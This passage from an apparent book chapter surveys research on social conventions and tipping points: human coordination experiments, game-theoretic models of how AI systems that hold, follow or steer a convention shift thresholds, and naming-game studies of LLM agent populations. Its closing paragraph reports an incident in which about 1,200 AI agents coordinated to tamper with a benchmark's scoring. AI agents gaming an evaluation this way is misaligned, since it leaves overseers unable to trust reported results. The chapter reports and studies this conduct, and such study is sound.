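In both experiments, only money was at stake. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, added party loyalty. Around the 2020 US presidential election, they put Americans into all-Democrat or all-Republican online groups of 12. In some groups, the two buttons showed the symbols @ and #. In others, they showed pictures of a triumphant Biden and a triumphant Trump. Whatever the buttons showed, randomly paired members each earned 200 points for making the same choice and 50 for making different ones.

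Once a group had a convention, the researchers offered a random half of its members 350 points for choosing the alternative, whatever their partner did. The other half kept their old payoffs. The experiment tests whether giving so many members an incentive to switch also leads the others to switch. It doesn't measure a critical mass, because the offer covered half of each group. The table shows how many people had switched by the final period.

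| | Neutral symbols | Partisan pictures |
|---|---|---|
| **Offered 350 points to switch** | 94% | 66% |
| **Old payoffs** | 76% | 22% |

With neutral symbols, most of the people who had no offer followed those who did. With partisan pictures, every Democratic group had settled on Biden and every Republican group on Trump, and a third of the people with an offer turned it down, giving up a certain 350 points for at most 200. These refusals also help to explain why the people without an offer did not switch. Their threshold for switching was one half, and the alternative's share in these groups averaged 44 percent. A minority that cares about the symbol can therefore hold back people who would otherwise have switched for the points.

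Everyone in a group supported the same party, so the resistance didn't come from rivalry within the groups. Participants with stronger feelings for one side and against the other were less likely to switch when the buttons showed the pictures, but not when they showed neutral symbols. The pictures also helped groups agree much faster at the start. Ehret and colleagues found some evidence that groups that agree quickly are harder to change later, whatever the buttons show, but the pictures' link to existing loyalties seems to explain most of the difference.

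Identity can also turn people against whoever promotes a change. In the 1950s, a council of local male leaders in the Meru District of Kenya banned female genital cutting. Many citizens saw the council as a puppet of the colonisers, and commitment to the practice seems to have grown. A greeting is a much smaller matter, but a lawyer who thinks "Dear" is part of being a proper lawyer has a reason to keep it however many other people drop it.

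### Why the estimates differ so much

Outside the laboratory, the best-known estimates come from qualitative studies of women in corporate leadership and politics. Centola and colleagues cite work that puts the critical mass at about 30 percent and later work that puts it closer to 40. Their own result fits the first figure quite well, but this is weak support because the studies proposed these percentages as hypotheses and did not vary the size of the minority while holding everything else constant. The studies also count every woman in an organisation, including any who are not trying to change how it behaves.

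Estimates are much smaller when they count only the people who start a change. A few hundred campaigners in a country of millions make up far less than 1 percent of the population, but by the time the convention tips, they may have recruited committed supporters who would count towards the critical mass in Centola's sense. Relying on success stories also biases these estimates downwards, since historians seldom write about tiny groups that fail.

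The number of committed people needed depends on how much they communicate, because people respond to what they encounter. In a model by Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, a committed minority that communicates a great deal needs to be only about a tenth as large as a randomly chosen one. In Centola's experiment everyone played about equally often, so the committed minority's share of people was nearly the same as its share of encounters. Centola told Scientific American that bots could act as a committed minority wherever people can't distinguish them from humans.

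Who meets whom has a less consistent effect. In Centola's simulations, the critical mass was slightly lower in sparse random networks, though still above 20 percent. But Mistry and colleagues found that partisan divisions made an established consensus harder to overturn.

The number of committed people needed also depends on how long they have. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed agents who move around a network while everyone else copies the majority of their neighbours. In many of the set-ups, the whole population eventually adopted the new convention, and the committed agents' mobility sped this up more than any other factor. A minority that looks too small after a year might therefore be large enough after ten. But simulated agents don't tire or hold grudges, so this doesn't show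 that patience would work as well among people.

Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021), writing about environmental norms, note that deliberate attempts to start such cascades in real communities have had mixed results. They argue that the same intervention can tip a population, do very little or provoke a backlash, depending partly on how burdensome the new behaviour is for each person. A single percentage for human societies would average over these differences. For a particular convention, it is more useful to ask how much evidence people want before they switch, what they lose by not matching others, how often they meet the committed minority, and whether the old convention means something to them.

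## What changes when many participants are copies of one AI system

Unlike human campaigners, copies of an AI system do not tire, compromise or disagree about what they want, and there can be a great many of them. A widely used AI system differs in four ways from the people in the standard models.

The AI share is the fraction of interactions in a population in which the other party is an AI system or the text being read comes from one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that about one in four web pages that a crawler could reach in August 2026 had AI-generated or AI-edited text. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because the share for a particular convention, such as one used in letters, could be much higher or lower.

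An AI system also doesn't adjust its habits between updates, whereas a person who keeps getting cold replies to "Dear" will eventually drop it. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models a more extreme case, in which people imitate whoever is doing well while the AI agents never change strategy.

Copies of one AI system also make correlated choices. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents sharing a base model can share strategies and biases, and describes such agents as the status quo because making them different takes resources. If each of n agents errs with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). As n grows, this variance shrinks toward zero for people who err independently (ρ = 0), but only toward ρσ² for copies of one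 model. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies AI agents in financial markets, shows that such errors also fail to cancel when the agents keep reacting to a situation they jointly create.

Finally, an AI system can be central to a social network because it deals with people who never deal with each other. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) reports that research on committed minorities already treats their placement in a network as important. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system as a hub that learns from everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. When the hub updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn, whereas several local systems do improve it. That result concerns beliefs with a correct answer, which conventions lack, so we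 can't use it to decide how fast an AI system should follow a convention, but the hub's ability to link separate groups does matter for conventions.

### When the AI system keeps the old convention

The calculations below illustrate the theory and are not published results. Suppose "Dear" and "Hi" are equally good, so the switching threshold is one half. A fraction s of correspondents are AI agents fixed on "Dear", and everyone writes to everyone else equally often. If a fraction x of the people have moved to "Hi", its share among all correspondents is (1 − s)x. Switching pays once this is above one half, which means

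x > 0.5/(1 − s)

Without AI agents, half the people have to switch from "Dear" to "Hi" before others gain by joining them. If AI agents keep using "Dear" and make up 20 percent of correspondents, 62.5 percent of people have to switch first, and with 40 percent the figure is 83 percent. At 50 percent, people gain nothing by switching even if they all do it, because "Hi" would then match only half of all correspondents.

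If people get twice as much from matching on "Hi", the threshold falls to one third, and only an AI share of at least two thirds blocks the change completely. Local contact helps a change spread through a large population, but it helps less against an AI system. In Ellison's circle, one "Hi" neighbour is enough to make someone switch. But if more than a third of each person's letters come from an AI system fixed on "Dear", that neighbour accounts for less than a third of the person's letters, and the change stops spreading.

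These thresholds also assume that people know how common each greeting is. In Centola's model, people judge from a dozen recent encounters. If AI agents fixed on the old name make up 20 percent of that model's population, the share of humans who must be committed to the new name for it to take over rises from about 24 percent to about 34 percent. If the AI agents used the new name, they could make it take over without any committed humans once they were about a quarter of the population.

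### Following, stabilizing and steering compared

The table uses the same reasoning to show, for each policy, what percentage of people must use "Hi" in their own writing before the rest benefit from switching. It assumes the followers have up-to-date information about what people write.

| Policy | Equally good, AI share 20% | Equally good, AI share 40% | "Hi" twice as good, AI share 20% | "Hi" twice as good, AI share 40% |
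|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizing "Dear" | 62.5% | 83% | 42% | 56% |
| Following by copying proportions | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Following by copying the majority | 50% | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| Steering towards "Hi" | 37.5% | 17% | 17% | 0% |

An assistant that copies proportions comes closest to having no effect, because with current information it leaves the threshold where it would be without AI. Suppose its developer last updated it when 10 percent of people wrote "Hi", and the AI share is 40 percent. The assistant still writes "Hi" in only a tenth of its letters. If the greetings are equally good, 77 percent of people would have to write "Hi" before the others gained by switching. The assistant therefore partly stabilizes the old convention between updates.

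When the two greetings are equally good, an assistant that copies the majority doesn't move the threshold, but it makes the change there abrupt. At an AI share of 40 percent, "Hi" makes up 29 percent of all letters when 49 percent of people use it, and 71 percent when 51 percent do. If "Hi" is the better greeting, the assistant delays the change, because it keeps writing "Dear" until half the people have switched, when a third would have been enough without it. The assistant would also make "Hi" easier to abandon later. Once the AI share reaches a third, the threshold is one half in both directions, so "Hi" loses the advantage its higher payoff gave it. A majority follower that counts its own letters as evidence of what people do is even more conservative, with the same thresholds as a stabilizer.

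A tiny committed minority is enough to shift the whole population if everyone copies proportions, but a sizeable one is needed if everyone copies the majority, according to earlier work reviewed in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019). An assistant that copies proportions keeps the minority's greeting in circulation, whereas one that copies the majority removes it, though people who care about payoffs won't follow a tiny minority just because an assistant does.

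When the greetings are equally good, steering lowers the threshold by as much as stabilizing raises it. The amount of steering needed for a change also depends on how strongly people respond to payoffs. In one of Cardillo and Masuda's stag hunt games, where people imitate others with higher payoffs, the critical mass fell from about 40 committed agents per 100 ordinary ones to about 8 when people responded more weakly to differences in payoff. A steering assistant might therefore have the most influence over conventions that people hardly care about.

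### When every copy changes at once

In Sandholm's simplified model, everyone adopts the best reply after each period's mistakes. If a population of 100 has two equally good greetings, switching from one to the other normally takes 51 independent mistakes in the same period. But if 30 members are AI agents and one model update moves them all to the other greeting, 21 mistakes among the remaining 70 members are enough.

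At a mistake rate of one in ten, 51 mistakes among 100 people happen in the same period about once in 1.6 trillion trillion periods. After the update to 30 AI agents, 21 mistakes among the other 70 participants are enough, and that happens about once in 340,000 periods. With 40 AI agents, 11 mistakes among 60 people are enough, and that happens about once in 29 periods. The update also lasts longer than a mistake, because the copies keep writing "Hi" until the next release and people have a new chance to join them each period.

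Before the update, however, the AI agents made a change less likely. While the 30 agents were fixed on "Dear", all 51 mistakes had to come from the 70 people. That is roughly 70 billion times less likely than 51 mistakes among 100 people. Conventions would still have long stable periods and sudden shifts, as in Young's model, but the shifts would tend to follow model releases.

Using several AI systems reduces the risk. If the 30 agents were divided equally among three systems with separate updates, one update would move only ten agents, and 41 mistakes would still be needed. This works only to the extent that developers choose independently, which is doubtful if they train on much the same text and copy one another's successes.

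Updates can change a model's word habits without anyone intending it. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality setting, in which OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures. Between December and March, mentions under that setting rose by nearly 3,900 percent, while the "Professional" and "Efficient" settings showed little change or slight decreases, according to Northeastern Global News (2026). No convention changed, because nobody needs to match anyone else's use of "goblin", but one training decision altered word choice in a great many conversations. The differences between settings also mean that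 copies of a model don't always change together, although the calculation assumes they do.

### Groups that move together

Economists have studied joint changes of this kind among people who agree to make them. In Young's model, two people leaving a convention together counts as two mistakes, with a probability of about ε², even if both gain. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton, 2012) instead gives profitable joint moves more importance than unprofitable moves by individuals. Newton's 2008 draft shows that in games with two players and two conventions, a convention that is better for both players is the stable one. Two hunters who could occasionally agree on a plan would therefore end up hunting stag, whereas Young's model predicts hare.

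A model update is like a coalition because many participants change at once. But coalition members move only when it benefits them, while an update can move copies to a worse convention as easily as to a better one. Newton also assumes that large coalitions are rarer than small ones because more people have to agree. That doesn't apply to updates, since updating a million copies takes no more agreement than updating a hundred.

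A group that switches conventions together can hold back a change even when the switch benefits its members. Suppose a firm has four members, who each write to the other three and to two outsiders. The outsiders all use "Dear". A member gets 1 point for each correspondent who shares their greeting if it is "Dear", and 1.5 if it is "Hi". Once the firm has adopted "Hi", each member gets 4.5 points. A member who went back to "Dear" alone would get only 2, but if all four went back together, each would get 5. A shared assistant that did what was best for the firm would return it to "Dear" and end a change that might have spread. If "Hi" were worth 2 points, each member would get 6 when the whole firm used it, so the same assistant would introduce it.

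In *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution*, Newton and Angus (2015) found that joint moves by local groups can greatly slow the adoption of a better convention on some networks and speed it up on others. Joint moves do not slow adoption when everyone interacts with everyone, and the 2013 draft adds that large enough coalitions speed it up on any network. An assistant that serves many small clients separately might therefore do more to preserve an inferior convention than one that coordinates a change for all of them.

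### When a convention favours one side

In the examples so far, everyone has the same interests. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2024) studies conventions that favour one group, and assumes that people depart from them partly on purpose. It cites an experiment by Lim and Neary in which about 21 percent of subjects departed from the best reply when they liked it less than the alternative, and about 2 percent did when they preferred it.

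Suppose rich and poor people must agree on terms or get nothing. Equal terms give each side 2, and unequal terms give the rich 3 and the poor 1. The rich gain by accepting equal terms once more than 60 percent of the poor insist on them, and the poor gain by accepting unequal terms once more than two thirds of the rich insist on them. Suppose also that people depart from a convention only towards the terms they prefer. If each group has 100 members, it takes about 60 poor people to overturn the unequal convention and about 67 rich people to overturn the equal one, so the equal convention is more durable. If there are 200 poor people and still 100 rich, it takes about 120 poor people to overturn the unequal convention, so that one becomes more durable.

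Being more numerous puts the poor at a disadvantage because each person acts independently, and 60 percent of a large group is less likely to act at the same time than 60 percent of a small one. The 2017 draft concedes that real acts of defiance are probably at least weakly correlated. An AI system could make them strongly correlated. If all the poor negotiated through one system and an update made it insist on equal terms, the size of their group would no longer put them at a disadvantage. If the system instead always kept to the customary terms and handled 40 percent of the poor's negotiations, the rich would gain nothing by accepting equal terms, even if every other poor person insisted on them.

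Forms of address can work this way too. French speakers choose between the familiar "tu" and the formal "vous", and the choice can mark one person as the other's superior. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2017), in *The Evolution of Egalitarian Sociolinguistic Conventions*, note that such status markers have been the norm in many Indo-European languages for at least 500 years, despite repeated challenges from egalitarians. A translation system also has to choose a pronoun, but it has no stake in the outcome. If it departs from custom, it will favour whichever side its training or instructions favour.

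### Populations with mixed choice rules

Adding AI systems to a population also means its members no longer all choose in the same way. *Conventions under Heterogeneous Behavioural Rules* (Newton, 2021) gives conditions under which this doesn't change the long-run prediction. Roughly, a behavioural rule favours convention A over convention B if someone following the rule is at least as ready to switch to A when certain others use A as to switch to B when those same others use B. If everyone's rule favours A in this sense, A is stochastically stable, even if some people calculate best replies and others imitate.

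Both kinds of following treat the two conventions alike, so they satisfy the condition for either one. Therefore, if followers that choose independently join a profession whose members' rules favour "Hi", "Hi" remains stochastically stable, although "Dear" may become stable as well. The theorem doesn't cover strict stabilizers, because it assumes that any combination of choices can eventually occur, which is impossible if some agents never stop writing "Dear".

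The part of the theorem on simultaneous changes also doesn't cover copies that update together, because it assumes independent choices. The 2019 draft has a separate result, with stricter conditions, for groups that move as a block. It holds if A is risk dominant in dealings with outsiders, A's payoff within the block is at least as high as B's, and the block chooses by its own members' payoffs. "Hi" meets the first two conditions if matching on it is worth 2 and matching on "Dear" is worth 1. Hare fails the second, because two stag hunters get a higher payoff than two hare hunters. The third may fail too, because developers might not choose a model's greeting by its users' payoffs.

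### What the calculations assume

The results depend above all on the assumption that people care about matching the AI system as much as they care about matching each other. Suppose instead that matching an AI agent is worth only a fraction w of matching a person. If AI agents stay with "Dear", and the greetings are otherwise equally good, switching to "Hi" pays when

x > 0.5 + ws/(2(1 − s))

When w is 1, this formula is the same as the earlier one. At an AI share of 40 percent, the threshold is 83 percent if w is 1, 67 percent if w is one half, and 50 percent if w is zero. When w is zero, the AI system has no effect, however many letters it writes.

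A low w is plausible. Someone typing a question to a chatbot has little reason to care whether their greetings match, and a lawyer whose correspondent uses an assistant presumably cares what the correspondent thinks, not what the assistant wrote. But if the lawyer can't tell AI-written letters from letters that people wrote themselves, the lawyer will take a run of letters that open with "Dear" as evidence that people expect "Dear", and will act as if w were close to 1. The effect would weaken if people could recognise AI-written letters, or learned from replies that their correspondents were happy with "Hi".

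The calculations also assume that users accept the default. If an assistant always writes "Dear" but half of its users change the greeting to what they would have written themselves, an AI share of 40 percent has the effect of one of 20 percent, and the threshold falls from 83 to 62.5 percent.

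## Conventions among AI agents alone

An AI agent that always writes "Dear", or that copies people's habits exactly, is a convenient simplification. Real language models respond to what they have just read, in ways nobody programmed directly. Researchers have therefore built populations of only AI agents and recorded which conventions form, how long they last and what overturns them.

### The naming game with language models

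Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with 24 agents, all copies of the same model. Each encounter had the same steps:

1. Chance picked two agents.
2. Each agent received the rules, ten letters in a random order, and a record of its own last five encounters.
3. Each chose a letter.
4. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

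The instructions told each agent to maximise its own points in a two-player game. They never mentioned a population, so no agent had a reason to aim for agreement across the group.

The populations still settled on one letter. Those using Meta's Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about the 15th round, with each agent taking a turn or two per round on average, while those using the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing among 26 letters.

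Every letter carried the same reward, so each should have become the convention about equally often. Instead, populations settled on some letters far more often than others, and the favoured letters differed between models. Sometimes this happened because a model preferred certain letters from the start. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most of them opened with A, and the populations settled on A. But populations of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents favoured particular letters even though these models had no detectable preference among the ten letters of the main game.

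To find the cause, the researchers followed Llama 3.1 agents through a game with two letters, Q and M. On the first move, the agents chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. On the second move, they nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, and the two letters stayed about even. The difference appeared on the third move, among agents that had failed once with each letter. These agents chose M 85 percent of the time if their latest partner had played M, but chose Q only 45 percent of the time if that partner had played Q. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, M's share rose to 56 percent. Agents then met M more often, which gave them more reason to play it.

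Testing a single agent with no history would have shown no bias. The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant doesn't seem to be the cause either, because a version of Llama 3.1 without that training showed a similar bias.

The researchers then looked for the critical mass, again with two letters. They started each population in full agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter was established. The lowest figure was a single agent in a population of 48 copies of Llama 3, which had a memory of three encounters instead of five. The highest, a majority, was for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents.

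Centola's human groups switched conventions when the minority reached about 25 percent, but people had little reason to prefer one name over another. An AI model's uneven reaction to its history works much like a difference in payoff, which also changed the critical mass substantially in Centola's model. The agents also strayed more often from the less favoured letter, the kind of uneven mistake rate that Bergin and Lipman warned about. The exact percentages depend on the deadline as well, because for most of the models a minority counted as successful only if it won within 30 rounds. A smaller minority might have won eventually.

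### Larger groups leave less to chance

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that a lean of a few percentage points toward one word grows in a large population of agents. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 on eleven pairs of words, such as "tall" and "short", from a collection designed to reveal stereotypes. Running a language model for every move of 10,000 agents would be very expensive, so they measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history of five encounters. They then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities, and checked that the results closely matched games between live models.

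In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had. It could also create one where they had none, or reverse an existing one. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies for "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi populations tended to settle on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his".

A lucky run of early matches can establish either word in a small group, but in a large group the luck averages out while any bias in how agents react to their histories keeps accumulating. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of populations that settled on "African" rose from 63 percent to 72, then 98, then 100 as the groups grew. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That threshold was two agents for one of Llama's pairs and around 10,000 for one of QwQ's. Group size can also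 reverse the preference. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

Anagnou and Salge conclude that the shared word in a large enough population is not a norm by their definition, because similar groups could not have settled on anything else. Lewis's definition is more permissive, requiring only that another regularity would have worked if everyone had expected it. For some pairs of words, the losing word would have been stable in a population that started with it, so it could survive as an established convention even though no new population would choose it.

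If thousands of copies of one model mostly follow each other, they will settle on whatever conventions the model tends to favour. Nobody chose that outcome, so it isn't steering, but it isn't following people either. This is awkward for a developer who thinks of following as the neutral policy.

### Who meets whom

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put the same simulated agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 members. In the most uneven network, about half the agents had only four or five neighbours, while a few had dozens. In a population of 10,000, the median critical mass was 3 percent when the committed agents were the best connected, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they were the least connected.

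If agents take part in conversations in proportion to their number of neighbours, a rough calculation suggests that these three figures represent nearly the same share of the conversation. The best-connected 2.5 percent had about 55 neighbours each, against an average of 8.6, so they supplied 0.025 × 55/8.6, or about 16 percent, of everything the population said. The least-connected 35 percent, with a little over four neighbours each, supplied about 17 percent. Agents placed at random supply a share equal to their share of the population, which is 16 percent. The committed agents' influence apparently depended on their share of the conversation. This supports measuring an AI system's influence by its AI share and not by how many copies are running.

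The medians hide large differences between models. The table shows each model's median critical mass for overturning the word its populations prefer and the word they don't, in populations of 10,000 with randomly placed committed agents.

| Model | Preferred word, anyone can meet | Preferred word, four neighbours each | Other word, anyone can meet | Other word, four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
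| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

For most of these models, a convention is easier to overturn when agents deal with only a few neighbours, so a test in which every agent interacts with every other can overstate its stability. Llama's preferred words are an exception. The table leaves out 15 cases, all with Llama, in which the established word collapsed without any committed agents. At the other extreme, 27 cases required at least 95 percent of the population to be committed.

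The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most of the time on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, populations always chose "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other, but always chose "he" when each agent had four neighbours. The agents' habits were identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from who met whom.

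Groups can also fail to reach a single convention. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games in which 16 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each had three neighbours and chose from ten letters. In the more clustered networks, partners chose the same letter in around 90 percent of encounters by the end, but different clusters often kept different letters. Agents that connected separate clusters matched their partners less often because their neighbours used different letters from each other.

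Agents with longer memories found it harder to agree. In the more open networks, the share of successful matches fell from 99.6 percent when agents remembered two encounters to 85 percent when they remembered ten, and more letters survived in both kinds of network. Old encounters kept influencing agents' choices after their neighbours had switched letters. Longer memories also made change harder in Centola's model.

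Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also tested whether agents repeated the choice that had earned them the most or chose the best reply to their partners' recent plays. The second explanation fitted better at every memory length, and it is essentially the rule that Young assumed for people. The researchers then gave 240 of the same histories to two other models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini 95 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did so 94 percent of the time, so the rule is probably not specific to Gemini. The models might still produce different conventions, though, because small differences in how agents reacted to a few histories decided whether Q or M prevailed.

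### Opinions with no reward for agreeing

The agents in the naming game matched each other partly because their instructions offered a reward for it. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a reward. They gave each of 50 agents with no memory one of two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of what all the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support.

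Let m be the lead of the first opinion, which is the share of agents that hold it minus the share that hold the other. It runs from −1 to 1. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula gave a good account of nearly all the choices. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is

P = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number h is the agents' bias, and it is positive if they lean towards the first opinion. The number β is their conformity, meaning how sharply they respond to the majority. If β is zero, the agent tosses a coin. If β is 1 and there is no bias, an agent facing a nearly even split roughly copies the proportions it sees. If β is very large, the agent simply copies the majority. The formula therefore covers both kinds of following, with every degree in between.

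It also shows when a population can stay stuck with an opinion that its members lean against. If every agent picks the first opinion with probability P, its expected lead is P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1, which equals tanh(β(m + h)). The population stays where it is if this matches the lead it already has:

m = tanh(β(m + h))

Suppose h is positive, but nearly everyone holds the second opinion, so m is close to −1. On a graph, the left side of the equation is a straight line and the right side is an S-shaped curve. The population can stay near −1 only if the curve meets the line there. A larger bias shifts the curve until it only just touches the line, and beyond that point they no longer meet on the negative side. Where they touch, their slopes are equal, so

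β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β)

This has a solution of the right kind only if β is above 1. Agents that respond to a majority less than proportionally can't get stuck. Putting this m back into the equation gives the largest bias that a stuck population can resist:

h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

At β = 2, this limit is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. With a bias of 0.2, which is below the limit, agents in an evenly split group would pick the first opinion 69 percent of the time. But if the group starts out united behind the second opinion, it settles with about 94 percent still holding it. With a bias of 0.3, agents in an evenly split group would pick the first opinion 77 percent of the time, and a group that started out united behind the second opinion would switch to the first. In a finite population, chance can also cause a group below the limit to switch, though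 the wait may be extremely long, as it was for Young's conventions.

De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary by starting groups with 95 percent of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs of opinions for each model. The boundary predicted fairly well which groups stayed there and which returned to the favoured side. The share of pairs in the region where groups can get stuck was more than 60 percent for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for a small Gemini model and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. They also report that more capable models tend to follow majorities more closely, which would make groups more likely to get stuck.

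The researchers then tested for hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions, by adding agents that never changed their opinion and later removing them. Thirty-five such agents were enough to switch the opinion of a group of 50 copies of Gemma on whether to classify people by gender self-identification or by biological sex, and the group kept its new opinion after these agents were removed. On energy, the group went back to favouring renewables after the stubborn agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

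In another version, the researchers changed the number of stubborn agents in steps, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. The group switched at a different point in each direction. A group that is merely slow to react can produce the same pattern, so the first version is better evidence of lasting change.

These are opinions rather than conventions, and the agents' only information was a list of what others thought. An agent with its own evidence or instructions might conform less. But the experiment shows that AI agents can keep each other to an established choice even without an incentive to match. If a model usually opens with "Hi" when nobody else has written yet, its developer still can't assume that a group of copies using "Dear" would switch to "Hi". If the copies respond strongly to the majority, they would stabilize "Dear" instead.

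### Are the agents repeating experiments they have read about?

Language models are trained on social science, including papers on the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents in the 2025 naming game may have recognised the set-up and reproduced the published result. The outcome would look the same if the agents had developed a convention themselves. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the matching word. Fewer predicted the outcome for the whole group. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code makes an agent keep only the last word that matched, which they think makes convergence trivial.

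Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They point out that the rule about matched words is a standard part of the naming game and treats all words alike, so it can't explain why some win more often. They also asked the models whether the game involved one opponent or a population, and the models always answered one opponent. An agent that followed the advice for two players would stay with the first word that matched. Since different pairs match on different words at first, a population of such agents would never agree. The textbook advice is also to keep to an established convention, so if agents had followed it, a committed minority would never have won, and Llama 3.1 populations would not have abandoned a convention by themselves.

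The reply deals well with the claim that the agents were reproducing a known outcome. The standard theory gives every word the same chance of winning, so Llama 3.1 could not have learned from a paper that M should beat Q. The reply is less conclusive about where the agents' way of reacting comes from. A model could well have learned from texts about games to keep what worked and switch after a failure, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that agents might infer such a strategy from prior knowledge. People can also draw on prior knowledge. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games. For predicting what AI agents will do, the origin of the rule matters less than whether they use it in situations that don't look like a game, which neither side tested.

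In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) looked for shortcuts in a larger set of twelve models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The models played the naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five encounters, and ten of the twelve formed conventions. Six did so in 50 encounters, the earliest point at which the study could detect one. Records of the early moves survive for five of those six, and in all five, both agents chose the first name on the list in each of the first 20 encounters. These agents seem to have been recalling a name, or at least not negotiating one.

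But all the agents had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still reached a convention every time, though most needed about 1.5 to 2.5 times as many encounters. The eighth did so in only two of three attempts and took at least 14 times as long. The five fastest models needed 75 to 129 encounters and still agreed on one name, so their agents shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its position. Simulated agents in the classical naming game, which start with no preferences, needed a median of 2,076 encounters. The 2025 experiment used shuffled lists from the beginning, so list order can't explain its results.

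Bin Tareaf also tested committed minorities of 10 to 40 percent and could estimate a critical mass for seven models. It was 20 percent for two of them and 30 percent or more for the other five. These are the smallest tested sizes that worked, so the true thresholds may be a little lower. In two other models, even a 40 percent minority failed. The models differ too much for any single percentage to describe AI agents in general.

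### What toy games show about deployed systems

The numbers from these experiments don't carry over to the AI agents that companies run today. Most of the experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, and the studies of group size and networks simulated such models from stored probabilities. Bin Tareaf says that small open models can't establish how frontier models behave. Even for the models tested, minor changes could determine whether conventions formed. One model formed them 90 percent of the time when an agent's character description was written as a sentence, but stopped when the description was formatted as a table. Another model formed conventions only when its instructions described the agents as self-interested, and then it always did.

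The games also omit much of what deployed agents have at work. A deployed agent can ask its counterpart which format to use, look up a standard, or follow a convention its developer has written into its instructions. Any of these could settle a coordination problem faster than trial and error. The games also gave agents a known number of points for matching. In an example from Anagnou and Salge, by contrast, a purchasing agent is instructed to "get a good deal" while it also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a score, so it is hard to say how much the purchasing agent would give up to match the supplier's agent. Finally, every population in the games consisted of copies of one model, with no people or rival systems.

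Two of the qualitative findings are more likely to carry over, because they appeared in different models and set-ups. Groups of agents can have preferences that tests of a single agent miss, and a group's history can keep it on a convention that its members would not choose if they started again. Both findings matter whenever agents mostly read each other's output, and agents already interact in large numbers. Passaro and colleagues mention an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring. The incident shows that large groups of agents can coordinate on something their developers don't want, though it doesn't show that they formed conventions in the way the naming game describes.

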